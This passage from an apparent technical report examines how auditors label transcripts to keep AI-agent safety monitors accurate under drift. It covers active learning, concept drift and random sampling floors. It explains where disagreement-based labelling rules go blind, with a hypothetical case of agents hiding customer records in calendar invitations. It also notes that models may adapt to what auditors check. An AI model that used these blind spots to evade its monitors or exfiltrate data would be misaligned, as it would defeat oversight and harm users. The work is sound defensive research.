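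Very large weights make the estimate unstable, so Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2019), in *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data*, drop labels whose weights exceed a threshold that rises with the size of the log. For 100,000 old transcripts, 1,000 candidate classifiers and 95% confidence, the threshold could be as low as 25. If 0.5% of the transcripts were of a kind that people had labelled only one time in a thousand, the estimate from the old log would leave that kind out. Dropping these labels improves the bound on average error, but that 0.5% could contain a rare kind of violation. The new phase should therefore cover these transcripts, and the 2019 method does query more often where the old labels are sparse.

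Both papers assume that old and new transcripts come from the same mix, so their weights correct for how people chose the old labels but not for a change in traffic. Correcting for that change means also multiplying each weight by a ratio: how common that kind of transcript is in the new mix, divided by how common it was in the old one. Auditors usually have to estimate this ratio, often by training a classifier to distinguish old transcripts from new ones. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives an old transcript a 75% chance of being new, the estimated ratio is 0.75/0.25, or 3.

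*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests this correction on four safety classifiers. For three of them, old and new texts were so easy to tell apart that every old text got the same minimum weight. Equal weights change nothing, so the correction had no effect, and it gave no error message. Reducing each text's representation to 32 numbers helped on the one type of shift where Leong measured the benefit. But perfect separation can also mean that no old transcript resembles the new ones, in which case reweighting old labels can't replace collecting new labels.

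Leong had more success detecting shifts. An alarm compared the latest 100 scores with a reference set by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. It detected about 87% of the artificial shifts, after 40 texts on average. Most of the shifted texts were harmful and the reference texts were harmless, which made the shifts relatively easy to detect. False alarms were 5.4 times as common on varied production traffic unless Leong recalibrated the alarm. An auditor can use such an alarm to decide when to collect new labels, but not to determine whether the monitor has become less accurate.

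### Guarantees for several groups

An auditor can prepare for many mixes at once instead of correcting for a new mix after it arrives. The error rate on any mixture of coding sessions and customer chats is a weighted average of the error rates on the two groups, so a monitor that is wrong on at most 3% of each group is wrong on at most 3% of any mixture.

*Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows that labelling only the disagreement region no longer works for this goal. The table adapts the paper's example, in which two classifiers, *h* and *h*′, agree on half of each group and disagree on the other half.

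| Group | Errors of both where they agree | Errors of *h* where they disagree | Errors of *h*′ where they disagree | Total for *h* | Total for *h*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding sessions | 0% | 25% | 34% | 12.5% | 17% |
| Customer chats | 50% | 33.3% | 0% | 41.7% | 25% |

An auditor with labels only from the disagreement region would choose *h*, because its highest group error rate there is 33.3%, compared with 34% for *h*′. Over all transcripts, *h*'s highest group error rate is much worse, at 41.7% compared with 25% for *h*′. Errors in the agreement region cannot change which classifier is better on a single group, but with several groups they can determine which group has the highest error rate.

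Rittler and Chaudhuri's solution is to label some transcripts from the agreement region of every group. This is relatively cheap, because the remaining classifiers all give the same answers there and one estimate per group serves them all. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their method needs about

(ν²/ε² + 1) · *Gd*θ² + *G*/ε²

labels for *G* groups, where θ is the largest disagreement coefficient of any group and ν is the lowest worst-group error rate that any candidate achieves. The second term is for the agreement region. With five groups, *d* = 100, θ = 5 and both ν and ε at 1%, the total is 75,000 labels, of which 50,000 are for the agreement region. Sampling each group at random would need about 1,050,000. If θ were 25, as assumed earlier for the monitor with 100 features, the method would need 675,000.

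Even 75,000 labels would use two and a half months of the running example's budget. The guarantee also covers only the groups the auditor listed, so a new product would need its own labels.

### When violations become more or less common

Label shift is a change in the share of transcripts that violate the policy, with no change in the mix of transcripts within the violations or within the harmless transcripts. For example, a new model version may violate the policy more often but in the same ways as before. An auditor can correct for label shift using old labels and the monitor's output on new traffic.

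Take the earlier monitor, which catches 80% of violations and flags 5% of harmless transcripts, and suppose that 10% of the transcripts on a shortlist used to be violations. The monitor flagged 12.5% of the shortlist then, and it flags 20% now. If the new share of violations is *p*, then

0.8*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.2,

so *p* is 20%. When retraining the monitor, the auditor should give each old violation a weight of 20/10, or 2, and each harmless transcript a weight of 80/90, or about 0.89.

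The result is wrong if the harmless transcripts have changed as well. Flags would also rise to 20% if violations stayed at 10% and the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 13.3%, for example because a new product generated unusual but acceptable transcripts. When violations are rare, even a tiny change in the false-positive rate could mislead the auditor, because a doubling of violations from 0.1% to 0.2% of all traffic would raise the share of transcripts flagged only from 5.075% to 5.15%.

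Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning under Label Shift*, point out that very large weights make this correction unstable. Their method first selects transcripts so that about half are predicted violations. It then uses smaller weights to correct for the remaining difference from the target mix, and chooses which labels to request with a version of Beygelzimer and colleagues' method. The first step introduces some bias because it relies on predicted labels. Zhao and colleagues prove bounds on error and label complexity, and a practical version needed up to 60% fewer labels in tests on photographs.

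One experiment suggests that active selection is no more vulnerable to a change in the mix than random sampling. In *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift*, Combes, Coeurjolly and Derville (2026) trained models to mark diseased areas on potato leaves and defects on steel plates. They varied the share of faulty images in the pool available for labelling and, separately, in the test set. The table shows how much of its F1 score each method lost on potato leaves when the share of faulty images in the test set fell from the pool's level to 5%.

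| Faulty images in the pool | Loss with entropy sampling | Loss with random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| 75% | 34.1% | 35.1% |
| 95% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| 100% | 51.6% | 50.2% |

The losses were nearly the same, and the ranking of the methods did not change. On steel plates, random sampling lost slightly more than entropy sampling. Entropy sampling's advantage depended mainly on how rare faulty images were in the pool. On potato leaves, its F1 score was 0.344 higher than random sampling's when 5% of the pool was faulty, but only 0.008 higher when the whole pool was. When faulty images were more common in the test set than in the pool, the scores hardly fell.

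Part of the loss probably comes from the F1 score itself, which falls when the cases of interest become rarer, even if the classifier is just as accurate on each kind of case. For example, a classifier that catches 80% of violations and flags 5% of harmless transcripts has an F1 score of about 0.87 when half the transcripts are violations and 0.58, a third lower, when 5% are. This drop would affect any classifier, however the auditor had chosen its training labels.

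Combes and colleagues changed the proportions of familiar kinds of images but introduced no new kinds, so their result does not contradict the evidence that committees can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar cases. It shows that random sampling from an old log gives no protection against a new mix. Their random labels came from the same stored pool as the actively chosen ones and were just as outdated. An auditor needs labels from current traffic, and reserving part of the budget for random draws from all new transcripts (a random floor) would supply them.

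## Why can the rule miss a change in which transcripts are violations?

A disagreement-based rule can miss a change in the correct labels because it never requests labels where its remaining classifiers agree. If the change affects only those transcripts, the rule collects the same labels and returns the same monitor as it would have without the change. Unlike covariate shift, concept drift makes some of the old labels wrong, and the rule keeps using them.

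### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose an auditor has been running CAL for some time, and let *A* be the current agreement region. Compare two worlds with the same history and the same future transcripts. In the first, every correct label stays as it was. In the second, the correct labels of some transcripts in *A* change, and no others do. CAL behaves identically in both:

1. It starts with the same version space in each world, because the histories are the same.
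2. If the next transcript is in *A*, CAL infers its label and discards nothing.
3. If the next transcript is outside *A*, its correct label is the same in both worlds. Whether CAL requests the label or infers it, it ends up discarding the same classifiers.
4. The version space can only shrink, so every transcript in *A* stays in the agreement region. Steps 2 and 3 therefore apply to each later transcript in turn.

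However long CAL runs, it makes the same requests, receives the same answers and produces the same final monitor in both worlds. The proof also applies to noise-tolerant rules that never restore a discarded classifier, such as A², as long as reviewers make the same mistakes in both worlds.

As with the violation rate earlier, no calculation from these data can distinguish deployments where such a change happened from those where it didn't. A test that flagged 90% of such changes would also flag 90% of the deployments where nothing had changed.

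CAL's guarantee fails because it requires the perfect classifier to be in the version space. After the change, the perfect classifier may be one that CAL discarded because of a label that was correct at the time.

Monitoring the traffic without labels can miss the same kind of change. According to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), such methods can detect a change only if the mix of cases changes too. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, checked this on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years, using four measures that tracked the model's inputs, scores, confidence and prediction entropy. Artificially changing the inputs clearly moved the measures of inputs and scores, but when only the correct labels changed, all four measures stayed exactly the same in every time window. None of the measures uses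 labels, so this second result was certain in advance, and Solozobov presents it as a verification. Solozobov also lists disagreement between models as a possible warning sign, but notes that it fails if all the models get worse in the same way.

### A new violation with a low score

In the earlier cut-off example, CAL processed a million transcripts with about 28 labels and located the cut-off at almost exactly 0.62. Suppose those transcripts were the first day's traffic. On the second day, agents start copying customer records into ordinary-looking calendar invitations. The monitor has never encountered this behaviour and gives these transcripts scores of about 0.10. They make up 500 transcripts a day, or 0.05% of traffic.

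CAL infers that all 500 are harmless. By the earlier formula, it requests about 12 more labels over the next 364 days, all for transcripts that score very close to 0.62 and none for a calendar invitation. In that time the monitor misses 182,000 violations.

Using all 1,000 daily labels on the transcripts closest to the cut-off would not help, because those also score about 0.62. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts a day would contain one of the invitations every two days on average.

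The invitations might not trigger an alarm on the distribution of scores. If 50,000 transcripts a day already scored about 0.10, another 500 would raise that number by only 1%, and ordinary day-to-day variation could easily hide the increase.

CAL can also fail to follow a change that begins at the boundary. After the first ten transcripts in the example, cut-offs between 0.60 and 0.70 were still possible. If a stricter policy then lowers the true cut-off to 0.50, every transcript that scores between 0.60 and 0.70 becomes a violation. Each new label rules out the cut-offs above that transcript's score, and CAL settles just above 0.60. It keeps missing the violations that score between 0.50 and 0.60, and every label it requests agrees with at least one remaining classifier. A method that retrains on recent labels could follow this change, because each new label near the boundary can move the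 boundary further.

### Changes near the boundary and far from it

*Active Learning with Evolving Streaming Data* (Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues, 2011) tested how the location of a change affects different query rules. Cases arrived one at a time, and the learner had to decide immediately whether to request each label. The labelling budget was a fixed share of the stream, and the classifier learned from each new label. The researchers tracked the classifier's errors on the labelled cases and replaced it with a newly trained one when those errors rose.

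They compared changes close to the classifier's boundary with changes far from it:

| Rule | Change near the boundary | Change far from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Caught | Missed entirely |
| Random sampling | Caught | Caught equally well |
| Uncertainty sampling with a random threshold | Caught | Caught, but less readily than by random sampling |

Uncertainty sampling put all its labels near the classifier's decision boundary, so it quickly detected changes in the correct answers there. It collected no labels far from the boundary, so tracking errors on labelled cases could not reveal a problem there. Random sampling ignores the classifier's confidence, so its ability to detect a change did not depend on where the change occurred.

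The third rule requests a label when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold, but it multiplies the threshold by a new random number for each case. When that number is high, the rule can request a label even if the classifier is almost certain. The threshold also falls slightly after each request and rises after each case the rule skips, which keeps the number of labels close to the budget.

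In the running example, suppose the classifier has a confidence of 50% on the 2,000 transcripts in the middle band and nearly 100% on the other 998,000. Suppose also that the random numbers come from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1. The threshold must then be about 0.24 for the rule to use 1,000 labels a day. The rule would select about 275 of the uncertain transcripts (14%) and 725 of the confident ones (0.07%). The auditor would see one of the 500 calendar invitations roughly every three days, compared with every two days under random sampling.

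This was an early result with simple classifiers, but the explanation does not depend on the type of classifier. The later journal version, *Active learning with drifting streaming data*, again warns that the usual strategies concentrate queries around the decision boundary.

A change that affects every kind of case will also affect those near the boundary, so uncertainty sampling has a chance of catching it. Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025) point out in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* that most methods combining active learning with drift detection assume this kind of change. In practice, a fault may affect only one machine, or only some customers may change their behaviour. To catch such local changes, their method reserves some labels for regions that have seemed stable. They tested it on predicting numbers, including British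 electricity prices, not on classifying text.

### Later tests on streams of text

In *Incremental Active Opinion Learning Over a Stream of Opinionated Documents*, Zimmermann, Ntoutsi and Spiliopoulou (2015) tested query rules for classifying product reviews and tweets as positive or negative while the connotations of words changed. In one version, the classifier's vocabulary included every word from the start. In the other, the researchers reordered the texts so that more and more new words appeared. They measured success by kappa.

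Uncertainty sampling did poorly in most of these tests. The table shows the share of texts for which each rule requested a label.

| Stream | Uncertainty | Random | Information gain | Result for uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, known words | 40% | 40% | 44% | About the same as random |
| Tweets, known words | 47% | 42% | 40% | About the same as random |
| Reviews, new words | 59% | 60% | 60% | Worse than random |
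| Tweets, new words | 88% | 31% | 52% | Good, but with far more labels |

The rule based on information gain did much better. It requests a label when the classifier's prediction fits well with what the classifier has already learned about the words in the text. For example, if "best" has appeared almost only in positive reviews, the rule favours another review that contains "best" and looks positive. If a person labels that review negative, what the classifier learned about the word may be out of date. This is almost the reverse of uncertainty sampling, because the rule checks predictions that earlier labels support well.

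These results are only weak evidence about audits. The rules requested labels for at least 31% of the texts, while the running example's auditor can label 0.1%. A program that relied on emoticons assigned the tweets' "correct" labels. Because Zimmermann and colleagues did not control where the changes occurred, the tests do not show whether uncertainty sampling did badly for the reason Zliobaite and colleagues identified.

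Other tests on text have been less discouraging. Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, simulated labelling tweets from three hurricanes. During each hurricane, the tweets changed from early warnings to topics such as relief donations. Random sampling and uncertainty sampling performed similarly when the labels contained no mistakes. However, the researchers scored every classifier on one fixed test set, so the comparison gives little evidence of how quickly each rule adapted to a change.

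*DriftGuard* (2026) updated a classifier of toxic comments with either a random balanced sample or a mix of high-risk and uncertain examples. The classifier updated with the mix caught 87.8% of toxic comments, compared with 85.0% for the one updated with the random sample, and its accuracy was about one percentage point higher. The paper also reports a lower overall share of missed toxic comments for the random sample, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures if both classifiers faced the same test. Because the mix included high-risk examples, the result does not show that uncertainty alone is a good way to choose examples.

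### Restarting the rule

A rule can escape the two-worlds argument by regularly discarding old labels. Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015) analysed a disagreement-based rule that does this in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*. They assume that the mix of transcripts stays fixed while the correct labels drift, which is the reverse of Yang's earlier setting. From one transcript to the next, the correct label may change for at most a share Δ of traffic (this Δ is unrelated to the slack Δₜ in noise-tolerant rules). They also assume that, at every moment, some candidate classifier is right about every transcript.

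The rule works in batches:

1. At the start of a batch, it puts every candidate classifier back into the version space, so the disagreement region again covers almost all traffic.
2. It requests labels for transcripts in the disagreement region, in rounds that double in length.
3. After each round, it discards the classifiers that made clearly more mistakes than the best one. It allows some extra mistakes, because drift may already have made some of the batch's labels out of date.
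4. After about √(*d*/Δ) transcripts, where *d* is the VC dimension, it starts again from step 1.

The length of the batch balances two kinds of error. In a batch of *M* transcripts, having too little evidence causes an error rate of about *d*/*M*, ignoring constants and logarithms. Over the same batch, the correct labels can change for a share Δ*M* of traffic. A longer batch reduces the first error but increases the second, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

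*M* = √(*d*/Δ).

Each error is then √(*d*Δ), so the monitor's error rate is also about √(*d*Δ). A batch needs about θ*d* labels, where θ is the disagreement coefficient. Dividing by the length of the batch gives the share of transcripts that people have to label:

θ*d*/*M* = θ√(*d*Δ).

If *d* = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the batches are 1,000 transcripts long and the error rate is about 1%. If θ is 1, people label about 1% of traffic, or 10,000 of the running example's million transcripts a day, which is ten times the auditor's budget.

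To find how much drift 1,000 labels a day can cover, the auditor sets θ√(*d*Δ) to 0.1% and solves for Δ. The last column of the table shows Δ times a million transcripts, which is the largest total change in a day.

| θ | Δ | Length of batch | Error rate | Labels a day | Total drift in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 1,000% of traffic |
| 1 | 0.0000001 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% of traffic |
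| 5 | 0.000000004 | 50,000 | 0.02% | 1,000 | 0.4% of traffic |

The number of labels needed is proportional to the square root of Δ, so an auditor with a tenth of the labels can keep up with only a hundredth of the drift. The first row describes extremely fast drift, in which the correct label of every transcript could change ten times a day. The drift in the second row would still be fast for most safety policies. For a linear separator with ten features and evenly spread transcripts, though, θ is between about 2.5 and 10. The third row uses θ = 5, and the same budget is enough for only a twenty-fifth of the drift in the second row.

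The figures show how these quantities scale and are not forecasts. With the theorem's logarithmic factors included, the bound on the error rate in the first row is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Hanneke and colleagues also give a faster algorithm for linear separators on evenly spread data, which removes the factor θ from the number of labels. But the constants in its proof are so large that the opening stage of each batch would take roughly 590 million labels per feature.

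Even an error rate of 0.1% is high when only 0.2% of transcripts are violations. The 500 calendar invitations make up 0.05% of traffic, so a monitor could miss all of them indefinitely without exceeding the second row's error rate. An average batch of 10,000 transcripts would contain only five of them, and the rule might well select none of them for labelling.

Restarting also requires a set of classifiers that includes one able to separate the invitations from harmless transcripts. If the candidates are only cut-offs on the monitor's score, none can flag invitations that score 0.10 without also flagging every harmless transcript with a higher score. An auditor who labelled an invitation would discover the problem, but the best cut-off would stay near 0.62 until somebody added a feature that distinguished the invitations.

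Auditors must also know Δ in advance to set the length of a batch. Hanneke and colleagues describe another algorithm that does not need Δ. It uses the longest recent stretch of transcripts on which some classifier still makes few mistakes. But it needs a label for every transcript, which would exceed the auditors' labelling budget.

A restarting rule handles a sudden change better than the change's effect on Δ might suggest. If a new policy relabels 1% of traffic overnight, Δ is 1% for that one step, far above any value in the table. Hanneke and colleagues note that, in their algorithm for linear separators, each label affects only the classifiers trained in its own batch. An occasional jump therefore does damage for only about one batch of transcripts. In the running example, a batch of 10,000 transcripts lasts less than 15 minutes.

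### Drift that labels cannot remove

More labels cannot always make mistakes rare, because some labels may already be out of date. Hanneke and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no algorithm for learning linear separators, or certain other classes of rule, can guarantee an error rate below about a seventh of √(*d*Δ) on every kind of traffic. This limit applies even if people label every transcript. It is about 0.14% in the first row of the table.

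The share of transcripts that the monitor gets wrong can fall towards zero if total drift grows more slowly than traffic. For linear separators and many other classes, no method can guarantee this otherwise. To prove this, Hanneke and colleagues consider a boundary that either shifts or stays where it is at each step, depending on a coin toss. Even someone who has seen every earlier label cannot predict the next toss, so if a shift would change the labels of 0.1% of traffic, their best guess is wrong on at least 0.05% on average. If shifts of this size continue at the same rate, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to traffic.

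Suppose a company revises its safety policy once a year, and each revision changes the correct label of 1% of transcripts. If traffic doubles every year, total drift grows more slowly than traffic, so the error rate can approach zero. If the company instead revises the policy by that much after every 100 million transcripts, total drift grows in proportion to traffic. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the error rate will approach zero, however good the query rule is.

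### What changes the correct label

A revised policy is the easiest cause to deal with, because the operator knows its date and wording. But the query rule will keep using outdated labels unless somebody marks them as invalid. In the earlier example of a ban on opening accounts on outside websites, 200 old transcripts showing that behaviour might be labelled "no violation". A disagreement-based rule will treat all 200 as evidence that the next transcript showing it is harmless too.

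Reviewers' standards can also change while the written policy stays the same. In experiments by Pandey and colleagues, people's labelling errors depended on the order in which they saw the cases. The researchers distinguish mistakes, which people make because they have not yet learned a category, from slips, which they make despite knowing it. A reviewer who has just seen a category many times thinks of it too readily and raises false alarms, and may miss a category they have hardly seen because it doesn't come to mind.

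A disagreement-based rule may affect reviewers in this way because it changes what they read. In the running example, 0.2% of randomly chosen transcripts are violations, compared with 40% of those in the middle band. Reviewers who move from one set to the other may start to judge similar transcripts differently. If they become stricter, their new labels will change the monitor only in the disagreement region, so it will apply the stricter standard there and the older, more lenient one elsewhere.

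Changes in judgement can hide real changes in behaviour. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a content-moderation system in which a language model labels a sample every day. In many policy areas, changing topics and inconsistent decisions about ambiguous cases caused more of the day-to-day variation in the estimated violation rate than sampling error did. When decisions are inconsistent, a larger sample alone does not make the estimate more reliable. Experts therefore examine widely viewed violations that recur in the daily samples and decide whether each is due to an unclear policy, a new threat or a false detection.

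New types of failure, such as the calendar invitations, usually change the traffic as well as the labels, so an auditor has some chance of noticing them without reading any transcripts. But a general alarm may be too coarse to detect them. In one of *DriftGuard*'s tests on online comments, a measure of change across all comments stayed below its threshold, while a measure restricted to identity-based harm exceeded it. The narrower measure was not available for the paper's second dataset. An auditor can set up a narrower alarm only for kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of, so it may not help with a new one.

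People or models may also adapt to what auditors check, which weakens any predictable way of selecting transcripts. *Active Weighted Aging Ensemble for Drifted Data Stream Classification* (2021) gives the example of fraudsters who reword e-mails to get past spam filters.

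## How should the budget be divided when deployment may shift?

An auditor who expects deployment to change should always spend part of the budget on transcripts drawn at random from current traffic. This random sample catches common new violations within days but can take months to catch rare ones. The rest of the budget can go to disputed or suspicious transcripts. Restarts, adaptive windows and alarms can also help, but each uses up labels.

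### What a random floor catches

If a new type of violation makes up a share *p* of traffic, a random label misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent labels all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one label falls on the new type is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table applies this to a floor of 200 labels a day in the running example of a million transcripts a day.

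| Share of traffic | Cases a day | Chance of catching one in a day | Chance in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 18% | 99.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 2% | 45% |

By the rule of three, it takes about 3/*p* randomly sampled labels to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one transcript of a type that makes up a fraction *p* of traffic. At 200 labels a day, that is about 15 days for a type that makes up 0.1% of traffic and 150 days for one that makes up 0.01%.

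People read one transcript in 5,000, so on average about 5,000 cases of a given type occur before a reviewer reads one, however common the type is. A rarer type takes longer to find, but its harm also accumulates more slowly. Whether the floor is large enough therefore depends on how much harm each case does. An operator might tolerate 5,000 rude replies but not 5,000 thefts of customer records.

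### Dividing the floor by stakes, version or novelty

An auditor can shorten the wait by dividing the floor into strata and sampling some more heavily. Suppose a new model version handles 20,000 of the million transcripts, and all 100 daily cases of a new violation occur there. A uniform floor has a 2% chance of catching one in a day. If half the floor goes to the new version, the chance rises to 39%, and about 200 cases occur on average before a reviewer reads one. The other transcripts then get less coverage. If the violation occurred only in those transcripts, the chance would fall from 2% to 1%.

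Auditors can divide transcripts into strata by version number, which is usually in the log. They can also divide them by stakes, based on an agent's permissions, such as whether it could send data outside the company, so this division doesn't depend on the monitor's output. Novelty is harder to use because it requires a measure of how much a transcript resembles earlier ones. Such a measure could miss customer records hidden in ordinary-looking calendar invitations, and it can't detect when a new policy changes the correct label for a familiar kind of transcript. Whichever strata they use, auditors should sample at random from every one. Otherwise they can't use the labels to estimate the overall violation rate.

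Stakes can guide the disagreement-based part of the budget too. *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) presents COAL, a disagreement-based rule for errors of unequal cost. COAL computes the range of costs that the remaining predictors give for each possible answer, and requests a label only if more than one answer could have the lowest cost. For example, the predictors might put the cost of ignoring a transcript between 0.3 and 0.9 and the cost of escalating it between 0.1 and 0.2. They disagree widely about the cost of ignoring it, but escalating always has the lower cost, so COAL requests no label. On a collection of Reuters news articles, COAL achieved a lower cost than random labelling while using a sixteenth as many queries. Its guarantees assume a fixed mix of cases, so it cannot replace the floor.

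### A small chance for every transcript

A query rule can also include the floor by giving every transcript a minimum probability of selection, *p*_min. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that with any fixed *p*_min above zero, their importance-weighted method eventually finds the best available classifier, provided the mix stays the same. By their bound, the method needs at most 2/*p*_min² times as many labels as ordinary training. A floor of 200 labels in a million transcripts gives a *p*_min of 0.02%, which makes the factor 50 million. The bound is far too pessimistic here, because a rule that used 0.02% for every transcript would be random sampling and would need no extra labels.

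The practical cost is noise, because transcripts with a small chance of selection get large weights. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show how this can make active selection worse than random sampling. When human labels correct a model's predictions, the variance of the estimate depends on the average of

(*y* − *f*(*x*))² / π(*x*),

where *f*(*x*) is the prediction and π(*x*) the probability of selection. A transcript with a large error and a tiny π contributes a huge amount. In their test on survey data about a presidential candidate's approval rating, a poorly trained model misjudged its own uncertainty, and active sampling gave less precise results than random sampling.

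Their remedy is to mix the two:

π_ρ(*x*) = (1 − ρ)π(*x*) + ρ*u*,

where *u* is the uniform probability and ρ is between 0 and 1. They proved that the best mixture is never worse than either method alone, and in the survey test it beat both. In practice, the auditor has to find the best ρ from an estimate of where the model makes errors. Li and colleagues show that their method approaches the best mixture in large samples if this estimate is accurate. In case it is not, they also offer a version that picks ρ for the worst errors within a chosen margin.

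In the invented day of traffic, mixing a query rule with random sampling can give a more precise estimate than using either alone. Suppose the monitor flags only the top band, and the query rule assigns 990 labels to the top and middle bands and 10 to the low band. After correction, the estimated number of violations has a standard error of about 5,500, compared with 1,100 for random sampling. An even mixture lowers it to about 770, and the best mixture, which is about 92% random, lowers it to 600. An auditor who also wants to improve the monitor would choose a smaller random share and accept a less precise estimate.

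### Restarting after a known change

When an operator releases a new model or rewrites a policy, the auditor can discard the old labels and restart the query rule. This takes about 27 labels for a single cut-off. For the monitor with 100 features discussed earlier, the theoretical guarantee becomes useful only after several times 2,500 labels, and collecting them could use the whole budget for more than a week.

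A policy change often doesn't require discarding all the old labels. In the example, the new ban on opening accounts on outside websites affected 200 of them. Relabelling those transcripts would take a fifth of one day's budget and preserve the other labels, as long as the auditor can find every transcript the new policy affects.

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) provides evidence that old data are often worth keeping. The study compared random forests, which combine many decision trees, on 11 data streams, including electricity prices, weather and insect sensors. It regularly retrained one version on all past cases and another on only the most recent batch. The version trained on all past cases was more accurate on eight streams, while the other did better on the electricity stream and both insect streams. A third version, never retrained after the first batch,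 did very badly on some streams. Its accuracy on one insect stream was 19%, compared with 55% for the version trained on all past cases and 58% for the one trained on the most recent batch.

Every case in these streams eventually received a label, but the auditor in the running example can label only one in a thousand. Discarding labels is therefore likely to do even more harm in an audit. However, the streams did not include a policy revision that makes particular old labels wrong.

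When the release date is known, the auditor can also raise the floor of random labels temporarily. Labelling 500 random transcripts a day for the first week after a release gives a 97% chance of catching at least one case of a new violation that makes up 0.1% of traffic, compared with 75% at the usual 200 a day.

### How much old data to keep

Many changes have no known date. The auditor then has to weigh too little evidence against outdated labels, as when choosing the length of a batch. If the mix and the correct labels together change by at most Δ between one labelled transcript and the next, training on the latest *r* labels gives an error of about

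√(*d*/*r*) + *r*Δ,

ignoring constants, where *d* is the VC dimension. The best *r* is about (*d*/Δ²)^(1/3), which gives an error of about (*d*Δ)^(1/3). This is larger than the √(*d*Δ) of the batch-restarting rule described earlier, because that rule assumes that some classifier is perfect at every moment.

Both calculations require the auditor to know Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, removed this requirement with a method that chooses *r* from the data:

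1. Start with the most recent labelled transcript, so that *r* is 1.
2. Measure every candidate classifier's error rate on the latest *r* transcripts and on the latest 2*r*.
3. If the largest difference between the two is small enough to be due to chance, double *r* and repeat step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and train on the latest *r* transcripts.

The resulting error is provably within a constant factor of what the best window guarantees. The proof requires independent samples of the traffic at each moment. In an audit, labels from the random floor come close to meeting this requirement, but those chosen by disagreement do not.

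Suppose 0.02% of traffic changes each day and *d* is 1. With a floor of 200 random labels a day, the formula gives a window of 10,000 labels, or 50 days, and an error of about 1%. If all 1,000 daily labels were random, the window would be 29 days and the error about 0.6%. Five times as many random labels would reduce the error by less than half.

In *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Han, Huang and Wang (2024) use a similar window to estimate a fixed model's current error rate. Their method compares each window with the shorter ones inside it and penalises the longer window if the estimates differ by more than chance would explain. If nothing has changed for the last *K* periods, the method does about as well as an auditor who knew *K*.

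Such methods react slowly when violations are rare. Suppose auditors label a floor of 200 transcripts a day and find 10 violations in the first 25 days, then 20 in the next five. The estimated violation rate is 2% from the last five days but 0.5% from all 30. With the constants in Han and colleagues' proof and 90% confidence, the method would still use all 30 days, because it allows for an error of 3.7 percentage points in the five-day estimate. An auditor would probably want less cautious constants.

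*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) later adapted the windowing idea to estimate how common each of many categories is. The method does not need a list of categories in advance, so it would suit an auditor who tracks types of violation and expects new ones.

### Alarms based on human labels

An auditor can also use the floor's labels to test whether the monitor has become less accurate. A standard statistical test is unsuitable if the auditor repeats it daily, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. Li (2026, *Who Drifted*) applied a common test of this kind to streams in which nothing changed, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of them.

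*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a test that auditors can check as often as they like. The test calculates an upper bound on the model's original error rate from labels collected before deployment. As new labels arrive, it updates a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. If the average never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a fixed limit, such as 5%, whatever kind of drift occurs.

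The strongest bounds of this kind come from a betting argument. In the running example, 300 violations a day, or 0.03% of traffic, are among the transcripts that the classifiers agree are harmless. Suppose the auditor wants to know if this share has risen to 0.08%. A simple betting test goes through the random labels as follows:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. If the label reveals one of these missed violations, multiply the stake by 0.08/0.03, or about 2.67. Otherwise multiply it by 0.9992/0.9997, which reduces it by 0.05%.
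3. Raise an alarm if the stake reaches 20.

If the share has not risen, the stake does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. If the share has risen to 0.08%, the stake takes about 10,500 labels to reach 20, or 53 days with a floor of 200 labels a day. If calendar invitations had caused the rise, a reviewer would have read one after about ten days and could have recognised the problem immediately. The test is more useful for a gradual rise in a known type of violation, where no single transcript is surprising.

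Averaging over the whole deployment also delays detection. If the error rate jumps after 100 good days, the average takes another 100 days to rise by half the size of the jump. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that an auditor can start a new test every day and act on the first alarm. This reacts faster, but makes a false alarm likely in the long run. If each test has at most a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the average wait for one is at least 1,000 days. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents another test for sudden changes, which has a shorter expected delay when the change does more harm.

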